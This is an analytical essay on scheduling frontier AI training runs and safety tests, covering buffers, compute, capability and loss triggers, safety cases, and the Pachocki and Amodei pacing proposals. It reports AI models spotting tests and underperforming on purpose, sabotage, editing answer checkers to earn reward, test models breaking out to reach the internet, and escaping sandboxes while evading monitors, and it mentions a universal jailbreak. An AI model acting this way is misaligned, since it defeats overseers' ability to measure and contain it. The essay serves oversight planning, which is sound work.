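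Anthropic expects an effect of this kind. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Anthropic says that each version of Claude helps build the next and that the gains compound. But usage is an input to research, so its growth is weak evidence of how much faster the research went. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is better evidence.

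Competition may also push developers in this direction. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to automate its own AI development, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If so, a more intense race could first lead to faster efficiency gains, and outsiders would see no new building or record-sized contract beforehand.

### Turning this into a range of dates

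A planner can combine these influences in four steps:

1. **Planned compute.** List the chips the developer has and those it expects, with delivery dates, and work out how long the run would take on each cluster.
2. **Efficiency gains.** Divide the computation needed by the gain since the last large run, using a low and a high estimate. The high estimate should allow for AI speeding up the research.
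3. **Rivals' lag.** Add the lag to the release date of the developer's current best model. By then rivals will probably have matched it, and the developer will want a successor.
4. **Supply limits.** For the late end of the range, allow for late chips, a shortage of power, and customers who need the existing machines. For the early end, assume that nothing goes wrong.

Suppose that today is 1 December 2026. A hypothetical developer released its best model on 1 October, after a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and wants its next model to be worth ten times as much computation. It has 100,000 chips of the kind described earlier and expects 200,000 more on 1 March. Its methods have improved by a factor of 1.5 to 4 since the last run.

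| | Early case | Late case |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| FLOP needed | 7.5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Chips used | the 100,000 already installed | the 200,000 new ones, three months late |
| Start | 1 December | 1 June |
| Length of run | 87 days | 116 days |
| Finish | 26 February | 25 September |

In the early case, the run ends before the new chips are due, so a planner who treated the delivery date as the start of the next run would miss the whole run. The early case requires the developer to take all its installed chips away from customers, which is costly. But if rivals are four months behind, they will match the current model around 1 February, and the developer may decide the successor is worth the cost.

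The planner should work to the early end of the range because the two possible mistakes have such different costs. If a safeguard is ready too soon, the developer has spent some money early and may have to update its work. If it is ready too late, the developer has to hold back a finished model while rivals catch up, or use the model without the safeguard. The total expected cost is lowest when

chance that the run finishes first = cost of a day early / (cost of a day early + cost of a day late)

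If having safeguards a day late is nine times as bad as having them a day early, the developer should accept a 10% chance of being late. If every finishing date in the range is equally likely, it needs its safeguards by about 19 March. If being a day late is 99 times as bad, the deadline moves to 28 February.

If work begins on 1 December, a safeguard that takes three months to build would be ready on 1 March, a day after the second deadline. In the early case, anything that must be in place before the run starts, such as security for the model's weights, is due immediately. The planner should redo the estimate whenever a contract changes, a rival releases a model or the developer's engineers find a large efficiency gain, since any of these can move the early date by months.

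## Deciding when to test

Once a planner has an early date for the next run, they can schedule the tests. Early tests give the developer the most time to respond, but only late tests can measure the finished model.

Tests also differ in how long they take. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes three common kinds:

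- A relative capability assessment compares the new model with one the developer has already judged safe, mostly on automated benchmarks. It takes days.
- A bottleneck assessment looks for a specific skill that experts think would-be attackers lack, such as practical laboratory work. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the results are worrying.
- A threat simulation acts out much of an attack, for example in a laboratory study of biological uplift with novices. It is the most realistic kind, but so expensive that the Forum suggests running it periodically and not for every model.

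### Six points at which to test

| When | What a test can catch | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run, on a smaller model | Abilities that already grow with scale | Little computation | Abilities that need the larger model or new training |
| During pretraining, on checkpoints | Departures from the forecast | Days of automated testing, plus some fine-tuning | Abilities that only post-training brings out |
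| After post-training | Most of what the model can do | Up to a couple of weeks, or more for a simulation | Gains from later tools and techniques |
| Before internal deployment | Risks that need no outside user, such as sabotage | A delay to the developer's own research | Misuse by the public |
| Before release | Weak safeguards | Lost revenue and outside testers' time | Attacks that only a large number of users would find |
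| After release, at intervals | New uses and better elicitation | Staff time, again and again | Harm between tests |

Developers can't test every model they train. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some skip testing for models trained with fewer than a certain number of FLOP, unless the model is specialized in something like biological sequences. Above that level, staff look for planned runs that could bring a large jump in capabilities because of a new architecture, a new modality or much more computation. If they expect a model well beyond the current frontier, they work out possible threats beforehand and may remove some of the training data. A FLOP cutoff works poorly for post-training, which can produce large gains with little computation.

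During the training run, testers can track benchmark scores and the loss on scientific or technical text at checkpoints. The Forum admits that nobody can reliably infer real-world abilities from these numbers, but a sharp departure from earlier generations is still a reason to look closer. So is a surprisingly low score, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

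A half-trained model often can't follow instructions, so testers should fine-tune a copy before testing it. The K2 Team's entire post-training took 13.3 days, so a shortened version on one or two checkpoints would fit easily into a three-month run. Testing during training is worthwhile because some dangers arise before release. A thief could steal the weights, and a model that acts autonomously or deceives its testers could cause trouble inside the company. If a checkpoint looks dangerous, the developer can tighten security for the rest of the run.

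After post-training, testers have the real model, but its safety training can hide its capabilities. They therefore need a version that rarely refuses, along with the best available tools and prompts.

**Before internal deployment.** Google DeepMind's policy requires a risk assessment for a new model's first external deployment, by which time staff may have used it for months. California's SB 53 covers part of this gap. It requires large developers to send the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set, a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

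Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* describes a stricter rule from November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on future models. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Two weeks is also about as long as a bottleneck assessment takes, but it is too short for a study with novices.

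Before release, the main remaining task is to test the safeguards in the exact form that users will encounter. The developer can first release the model to a few trusted users, or with strict usage limits, while testing continues. The Forum considers this approach low-risk when the concern is misuse by people with few resources, but it protects poorly against sudden, severe harm.

Testing a model at intervals after release can detect capabilities that users have discovered or that better tools have added. These tests are most useful for hosted models, because a developer can't recall downloaded weights.

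### Rules for starting a test

Nine of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) include commitments on when to test. The table shows some of these commitments alongside the rule in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Policy | When the developer tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation |
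| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| Microsoft | Light tests during pretraining, after it, before deployment and at least every six months; deeper tests for frontier models |
| Google DeepMind | At the first external release, then for versions with meaningful new capabilities |
| OpenAI | Before any deployment with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover, including major internal agents |
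| EU Code of Practice | Light tests at set trigger points; a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market |

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluation as work that continues throughout a model's life. As METR quotes it, developers can define the trigger points for evaluation by time, training computation, stage of development, number of users, computation per answer, or the tools a model can use. They must also update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. Combining frequent light tests with occasional thorough ones makes sense because an automated test can catch a change soon after it happens, and experts can then find out what it means.

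Words such as "meaningful" and "plausible" leave the developer to decide when to test. Anthropic's former rule, which called for testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months, whichever came first, was easier to check. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, and Anthropic estimated its rise from automated tests in risky fields. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold rise takes 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would come first. If progress doubled in speed, to 81-fold a year, the fourfold rise would take 3.8 months and would trigger testing before the six-month limit did.

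Anthropic found the rule hard to follow. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy history that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. Some of the tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole scheme. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, but not with each new model. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Risk Reports go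 further than the system cards that accompany new models, because they assess the overall level of risk.

The new rule covers internal models better, but it no longer has a numerical trigger for thorough testing. The 30 days also start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about a model, not when staff begin using it. Outsiders could spot a missed test more easily if Anthropic restored a numerical trigger and kept the reports.

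### How large the safety buffer has to be

Under Anthropic's former *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model without stronger safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. How far is sufficient, and so how large the safety buffer must be, depends mostly on how fast the ability grows and how long the safeguards take:

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−T / D)

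D is the time the ability takes to double, and T is the time the developer needs to respond. Suppose an ability doubles every four months, close to the recent pace of METR's time horizons, and safeguards take six months to build. The ability will grow by a factor of 2^(T/D) = 2^1.5, or about 2.8, while the developer builds them. The developer must therefore start work by the time the ability reaches about 35% of the dangerous level.

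That would be enough if testers measured the ability continuously. If they test every six weeks, the ability can grow by 30% before they notice that it has passed the trigger, which lowers the trigger to 27%. If they also need two weeks to run the test and agree on the result, T is eight months and the trigger is 25%. A developer that considers a 16-hour time horizon dangerous would then have to start work on the safeguards at four hours.

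The next table shows how the trigger changes with the testing interval and the growth rate, with six months for safeguards and two weeks for results as before.

| Time between tests | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 45% | 25% | 16% |
| Three months | 39% | 19% | 11% |
| Six months | 29% | 11% | 6% |

Building safeguards faster helps more than testing more often. In the four-month column, a developer that tested continuously could raise its trigger from 25% to 32%. One that kept the six-week cycle but halved the building time could raise it to 42%. One that had already built its safeguards and only had to switch them on could raise it to as much as 71%.

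These percentages apply only to a measure that can keep doubling, such as a time horizon. A success rate above 50% can't double, so planners should extrapolate success rates with the curves used for forecasting. The percentages also assume that the test measures the full ability. If elicitation brings out only half of it, the developer has to act at a measured 12.5% instead of 25%.

Anthropic's first policy had a buffer of this kind, a factor of six in scale. With a test at every fourfold increase, growth between two tests could use up most of that buffer, leaving a factor of 1.5, or 2.2 months of progress at ninefold growth a year. Anthropic later acknowledged that its tests in one field hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions, and judged the risk minimal because abilities were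 improving fairly smoothly with scale.

### What a sudden jump does to the calculation

Take the developer with a trigger of 25%, whose last test found the ability at 24% of the dangerous level. If growth stays smooth, the next test will find 31%, and the developer will have more than six months left, as planned. But suppose that a new model arrives in the meantime and the ability jumps:

| Jump | New level | Time left at the usual growth rate |
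|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 48% | 4.2 months |
| Fourfold | 96% | about a week |
| Fivefold | 120% | none |

Even the twofold jump leaves too little time for a safeguard that takes six months to prepare. To allow for a fivefold jump, the developer would have to lower its trigger to 5%. At that level, the ability is hard to distinguish from noise in a test, and almost every model would set off the trigger. No trigger percentage gives early warning of an ability that earlier models lacked entirely, like those that appeared between neighbouring checkpoints in the Pythia models.

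Some jumps in ability are predictable because they come when a training run finishes, rather than evenly over time. A developer that increases computation tenfold in one step gets one new model to test, while one that takes two steps of about threefold gets an extra test halfway. The Frontier Model Forum likewise observes that developers who scale in small, planned steps, or who monitor closely, face fewer surprises. For abilities that could appear from nothing, the developer must either have safeguards ready before the run or be willing to keep the finished model locked away while it builds them.

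### Tests that understate the danger

Leaving out a basic elicitation technique can matter more than testing a few weeks late. For example, a tester who tries each task only once can badly underestimate what a misuser could do with many attempts. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Only seven of the twelve policies METR compared commit to eliciting a model's full capabilities.

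Better elicitation doesn't help if a model recognizes the test and holds back. In April 2025, the Forum judged that models didn't yet pose a significant risk of doing this unprompted, though some developers had started to cross-check answers and look for suspicious reasoning. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use, even when it doesn't say so. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes this finding and argues that remarks such as "this looks like a test" should be most common in models that are clever enough to recognize a test but not to keep quiet about it. Opus 4.6 made fewer such remarks than its predecessor on Anthropic's measure, which could mean that it recognized fewer tests or that it commented on fewer of them.

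Suppose, for example, that a model would sabotage 2% of real tasks but never does so when it recognizes a test. In 500 tests that it can't recognize, testers would expect ten cases of sabotage and would almost certainly see at least one. If it recognizes 90% of the tests, they should expect one case, and there is a 37% chance that they see none. Running more tests of the same kind is an inefficient way to fix this. Testers would do better to take tasks from real internal use, which are harder for the model to distinguish from real work.

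Pachocki warns that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable, so it may not catch such behaviour either. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor that worked on one model will work as well on the next. It could retest the monitor on each new model by instructing the model to pursue a harmless hidden goal and measuring how often the monitor detects it. If the detection rate falls, the developer should give less weight to reasoning that looks harmless.

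Testing early checkpoints can provide some protection here. A less capable model is probably worse at recognizing tests, so its scores give a baseline. If a later checkpoint has a lower loss but suddenly does worse only on cyberattack tests, the testers should be suspicious of the result.

### Shortened tests and unfinished checks

Competition puts pressure on testing in the last weeks before release, when testers need the final model and the company wants to sell it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for evaluations that had previously taken months. A few days is enough for automated benchmarks, but it is at the low end of the Forum's range for a bottleneck assessment and far too short for a threat simulation.

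Outside testers may also have no further chance to test after finding a problem. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 and found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards to keep ordinary users from such abilities, but the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a general way around those safeguards, in six hours.

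OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the fix, but the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration before release. Transformer objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. It doesn't claim they worked badly, and they may have worked well. The same problem will recur whenever outside testers find a flaw and the schedule ends with their first round of testing. The developer should reserve time for a repair and a second round, and treat any later change to the safeguards as a new version to test.

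### When the test environment fails

Testing dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that since July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed cases in which models under test did things their developers hadn't planned or had forbidden. Some reached the internet and broke into websites, reportedly without significant consequences so far.

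These cases show that a test with tools is already a kind of deployment, although the usual schedule is based on the assumption that a model can do no harm until someone deploys it. Such tests are risky because testers deliberately remove refusals and encourage the model to attack things. The developer therefore has to check the test environment before the first such test, and again whenever a more capable model uses it. A rehearsal with an older model would find simple mistakes at lower risk, but not the weaknesses that only the new model could exploit.

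Containment work takes people as well as time. Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to work on security, safeguards and alignment, plans to move more than 100 others, and is strengthening the environments where it tests new models. A planner should schedule the containment work before the capability tests, since a delay in containment will delay the tests.

### Whether more testing time would help

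A longer testing period before release arguably adds little. Testers can find some flaws quickly, as the institute did when it found its jailbreak in six hours. They may miss others because a few testers can't try everything that millions of users will, and a limited release with close monitoring may produce more evidence than another month in the laboratory.

The benefit of extra testing time depends on how hard the remaining flaws are to find. Suppose a team tests for 80 hours a week and finds flaws at a constant rate.

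| Average time needed to find the flaw | Chance of finding it in one week | Chance in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 200 hours | 33% | 80% |
| 20,000 hours | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Three more weeks of testing barely change the chance of finding the easiest and hardest flaws, but they greatly increase the chance of finding flaws of medium difficulty. A small group of determined attackers could also find those flaws within weeks of release. Short tests are therefore easiest to justify for models whose misuse would do limited, reversible harm. They are hard to justify for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the developer can't rely on learning from the first real case and the most informative test is a slow study with novices.

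*Beware delaying public deployment* objects to delays for a different reason. It argues that a model capable of taking over would become dangerous inside the company, well before release, so delaying the public launch would come too late. The delay would also widen the gap between what the company has and what the public knows about, leaving society less time to react. This is a good argument for testing earlier, but not an argument against thorough testing before internal use.

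Anthropic's recent decisions partly meet it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures can keep up. On its own, that pause would create the gap the essay warns about, but Reuters adds that Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

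Outsiders can narrow the gap further by working inside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that legislation cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. They could examine checkpoints during the training run and prepare their tests before the model is finished. They would then need the last weeks before release mainly to test the final safeguards, which nobody can test earlier.

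## Setting conditions for starting a larger run

Test results are much more likely to stop a training run if the developer decides beforehand which results would stop it. A workable condition has a trigger, a list of safeguards that must be in place once a run reaches that trigger, and someone who decides whether they are in place. For example, a developer might promise not to start a run that it expects to reach a loss below 0.70 until outside evaluators confirm that a new monitor works. Most of the debate so far has been about the trigger, which can be computation, measured capability or loss.

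### Computation

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP. California's total includes compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

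Computation is the earliest trigger, because a developer knows roughly how much a run will use before starting it. The EU requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass its threshold. On a cluster of 100,000 chips that each do 10^15 useful operations per second, a run of 10^27 FLOP would pass the EU threshold after 28 hours and the American ones in under 12 days.

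These laws mainly require developers to assess risks, publish their safety policies and report incidents. None of them stops a run at its threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models based on the Californian and EU definitions. Its risk process applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal use where a model might get around oversight, so it comes late for a decision about training.

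Developers can also train a very capable model without crossing a FLOP threshold. If training efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10^25, which is below the American thresholds and barely above the European one. Post-training can also raise capability with relatively little extra compute. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 20% for reasoning training. The total is 9.6 × 10^25, still under 10^26, but if the reasoning training is worth a tenfold increase in pretraining, as Epoch AI estimated for some benchmarks, the model could match one pretrained with 8 × 10^26.

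### Measured capability and loss

Capability is the condition closest to what people worry about, and the one company policies rely on most. METR found that early policies set conditions for halting development as well as deployment if safeguards were insufficient for the model's abilities. A developer can't test a model before training it, so it has to apply the condition to its current best model, with a safety buffer, or to a forecast of the next model's abilities. A developer that wants to avoid meeting the condition can choose tests its model does badly on, make little effort to elicit the model's abilities, or test late. A model that recognizes the tests might also perform below its ability without the developer knowing.

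A developer can forecast loss before the run and track it throughout. Unlike a FLOP count, loss also reflects better training methods, but it doesn't show which dangerous abilities the model has.

Developers normally want a low loss, so testers worry that test text has leaked into the training data. A loss limit would instead give developers a reason to do badly on the test. Suppose licence notices at the top of files make up 2% of the tokens in the test code. A developer could train its model to predict these notices badly, adding 3 to the loss on each of those tokens. This would raise the average loss by 0.06, so a model that should score 0.70 would score 0.76 and write working code just as well.

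| Trigger | What it measures | Earliest use | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Resources put into training | When planning the run | More efficient methods, post-training |
| Capability | Success on chosen tasks | On the current model before the run, then on checkpoints | Weak elicitation, convenient tests, late testing |
| Loss | Prediction of unseen text | Forecast before the run, then continuously | Post-training, deliberate errors on the test text |

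A planner can combine planned computation, loss and capability tests. Planned computation is useful for deciding which runs need a review, because a large cluster is hard to hide and the review can begin early. During the run, loss can show whether the model is ahead of its forecast. The choice of safeguards should depend on the capability tests, since cyber and biological capabilities call for different protections.

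### A safety case for a training run

Whichever trigger a developer uses, the developer also has to state what evidence would allow the run to go ahead. This evidence could take the form of a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They note that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning.

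In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed guidelines for applying safety cases to training. It argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three main parts of the guidelines.

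**Alignment training.** The first aim is to avoid rewarding bad behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, for example by editing the program that checks its answer. Training then makes the model more likely to do it again. OpenAI recommends that developers use AI agents and manual review to clean up their training tasks, and adjust the graders to penalize such exploits. Developers should also track how often a model recognizes that someone is testing it, and set "blocking thresholds" for this, presumably levels at which the run can't continue.

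OpenAI also wants to keep the model's chain of thought hidden from automated graders. If a grader marked the model down for writing "I'll edit the checker", the model would learn either to stop cheating or to cheat without writing it down, and the score wouldn't show which.

**Containment.** A model that has learned to misbehave should still be unable to reach anything outside its test environment. OpenAI suggests repeatedly using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes and surrounding infrastructure, with a safety analysis before each exercise. The exercise should include every service the model could access during training, even a stored copy of web pages. Developers should also log what the agents do and keep the logs in storage that nobody can overwrite, so that investigators can rely on them after an incident.

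**Monitoring.** A live monitor should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before harm occurs. However, catching more of these actions usually means raising more false alarms. Suppose a run produces a million attempts at tasks each day, and ten of them include a real attempt to escape. A monitor that catches 99% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and training would hardly advance if each one paused the run. The developer could add a slower second check that confirms 95% of the real cases flagged and only 0.1% of the false alarms. Staff would then see about ten false alarms and nine real ones a day, but the two checks together would miss about one real case in seventeen.

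A safety case has to combine the three parts into one argument, and the result depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model makes a serious attempt to escape during a run, a 5% chance that the sandbox then fails, and a 10% chance that the monitor misses the attempt. If the sandbox and monitor fail independently, the risk of an undetected escape is 0.05%. But a model capable of escaping the sandbox may also know how to avoid the monitor. If the monitor misses 80% of the attempts that beat the sandbox, the risk is 0.4%, eight times as high. The safety case therefore needs tests in which a capable model tries to defeat the sandbox and the monitor together.

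The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. This is partly reasonable, since that is when a model starts to take many actions in an environment. But by then the developer has already finished pretraining, which produced much of the model's ability and weights worth stealing. A planner who followed only these guidelines would have no condition for starting pretraining, the most expensive part of the run.

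OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further. The company says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI still judges its own evidence, and outsiders can't tell from the public description what result would make a model fail.

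### Pachocki's common limits

One company's conditions don't bind its rivals. In a post that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki therefore proposed that all frontier developers commit to common limits on development, based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The first limit would come with a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and developers could pass the limit once they reached the milestone. Later limits would work the same way. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and on how to search for weaknesses in one another's safety cases, before anyone first uses the models.

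He favours loss because he thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and because loss works as a measure no matter how much of the research AI has done. A FLOP limit set this year could be far too loose next year if automated research made training several times as efficient. A loss limit would not need adjusting for that gain in efficiency.

According to Mint, Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure: developers use different test data and training mixtures, loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it doesn't capture gains from outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

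The unknown floor would make it hard to space out successive limits, because the same reduction in the limit could take one ordinary generation or several. Suppose developers lower the limit from 0.70 to 0.65, and the part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−0.1), where C is the computation. If the floor is 0.40, that part has to fall from 0.30 to 0.25, which takes about six times as much computation. If the floor is 0.60, it has to fall from 0.10 to 0.05, which takes about a thousand times as much.

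The milestone needs as much work as the limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Pachocki didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. The milestone could be a score on tests in which models pursue harmless hidden goals. If a new monitor detected 59 out of 59 such goals, developers could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of goals of that kind. This would be a clear pass mark, but real hidden goals might differ from those that testers invent.

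The Vanguard USA noted that no other developer had agreed to the proposal. Some evaluators still welcomed it. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around. An agreement among competitors could also raise legal problems, since companies that jointly hold back a product can look like a cartel. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) gives developers advice on this. A law that set the limit would avoid most of the antitrust risk.

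### Different tokenizers

David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that developers split text into tokens differently. By his account, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its loss per token is lower and its models would seem closer to any fixed limit. The fair comparison is by the amount of text:

loss per character = loss per token / average number of characters per token

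Suppose developer A's model has a loss of 0.80 per token and its tokens average four characters, while developer B's model has a loss of 0.65 per token and its tokens average three characters.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Characters per token | 4 | 3 |
| Loss per character | 0.200 | 0.217 |

B's model looks better per token but predicts the same text worse than A's. Under a limit of 0.70 per token, B would have to stop while A could continue. For A, 0.70 per token is 0.175 per character, so the equivalent limit for B would be 0.525 per token.

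OpenAI staff replied to Manheim that they hadn't made a specific proposal and that the adjustment isn't hard. They are right that the arithmetic is easy, but that doesn't answer Manheim's complaint that a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why its rule needs adjusting to be fair. Converting to characters also doesn't remove the effect of different training data. OpenAI's test text is its own code, and a developer that trained on less code of that style would have a higher loss on it even if its model were equally capable. An independent body could reduce this problem by keeping secret test sets of code, scientific papers and ordinary prose, and measuring every developer's loss on all of them.

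### What a loss limit leaves out

Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Manheim's post, raises several objections that converting units would not resolve. He says a limit on pretraining loss would allow unlimited post-training, and he thinks developers could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities they want. Manheim replies that perplexity is harder to game than most plausible metrics, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its result on a known dataset. He agrees that limiting pretraining alone is insufficient, and would start by stopping all training until developers have agreed on rules.

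Another of Stein-Perlman's objections applies to capability limits too. If developers may not train a model above some level but continue their research, their methods will keep improving. If efficiency triples every year and a limit holds for two years, the first run after the limit lifts would be equivalent to a run with nine times the computation at the start. A rival that had stolen the methods could do such a run without waiting for the limit to lift. He would rather cap computation or, failing that, require a delay before developers deploy new models. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, so developers might never reach the milestone, or might settle for one that is weak evidence of safety.

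PYMNTS reports a different criticism from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. A model can give the right tokens a high probability on average and still choose wrongly at the one step that matters. This is a good reason not to infer particular abilities from loss, but it is a weaker objection to using loss as a trigger for closer inspection, because a trigger only has to track general capability.

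Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" allows for a way to fix the first gap. Developers could set a second limit on what a model can do after post-training, measured on automatically checked tasks, and stop at whichever limit they reach first. They would then need to agree on how to elicit a model's capabilities as well as on loss, because a developer that tested without tools or long reasoning would stay under the second limit for longer.

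### Amodei's proposals for law

Amodei describes the second part of his essay, published on 30 November 2026, as an early outline of frontier AI legislation. He names five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

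Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, under the proposed laws, a developer would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and again before release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could then block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that regulators would have to follow a defined procedure to do so.

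This goes beyond what Anthropic asked for in June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for government power to stop or at least discourage companies from releasing models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. ypyl's summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) says the June plan would have required testing above a compute threshold. Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to compute caps for deciding when to block a model. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and a developer could not train or deploy a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety.

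He gives no values for these thresholds. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations to perplexity but hasn't named a concrete alternative metric. An agency can change the thresholds faster than a legislature can, but developers can't plan a run around them until the agency sets them.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. Anthropic itself wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He adds that large developers already test their models before release, so a law that requires testing changes little unless a bad result has consequences. An agency with the power to block training could impose such consequences, provided it had staff able to challenge a developer's evidence.

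### A wait before a new model helps build the next

The proposal with the clearest number is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could use a much more capable model for safety work but not to improve the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares this to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from speeding up out of control. Anthropic's own trial version lasts 14 days.

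Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under the legal version.

The real delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the old model during the wait. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days delays the next model by

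delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

provided the research takes longer than the wait. If the new model doubles the speed, a 14-day wait costs 7 days and a 90-day wait costs 45. Over six generations, that is six weeks for the short wait and about nine months for the long one. If the new model makes research ten times as fast, the 90-day wait costs 81 days. The rule therefore slows a developer most when its new model would speed up research most, which a fixed cap on computation doesn't do.

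A developer might avoid the wait by releasing many small upgrades, none of them "much more capable" than the last. The law could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that completed a wait. The exemption for safety work is harder to police, because a method that makes training more stable, for example, could improve both safety and capability.

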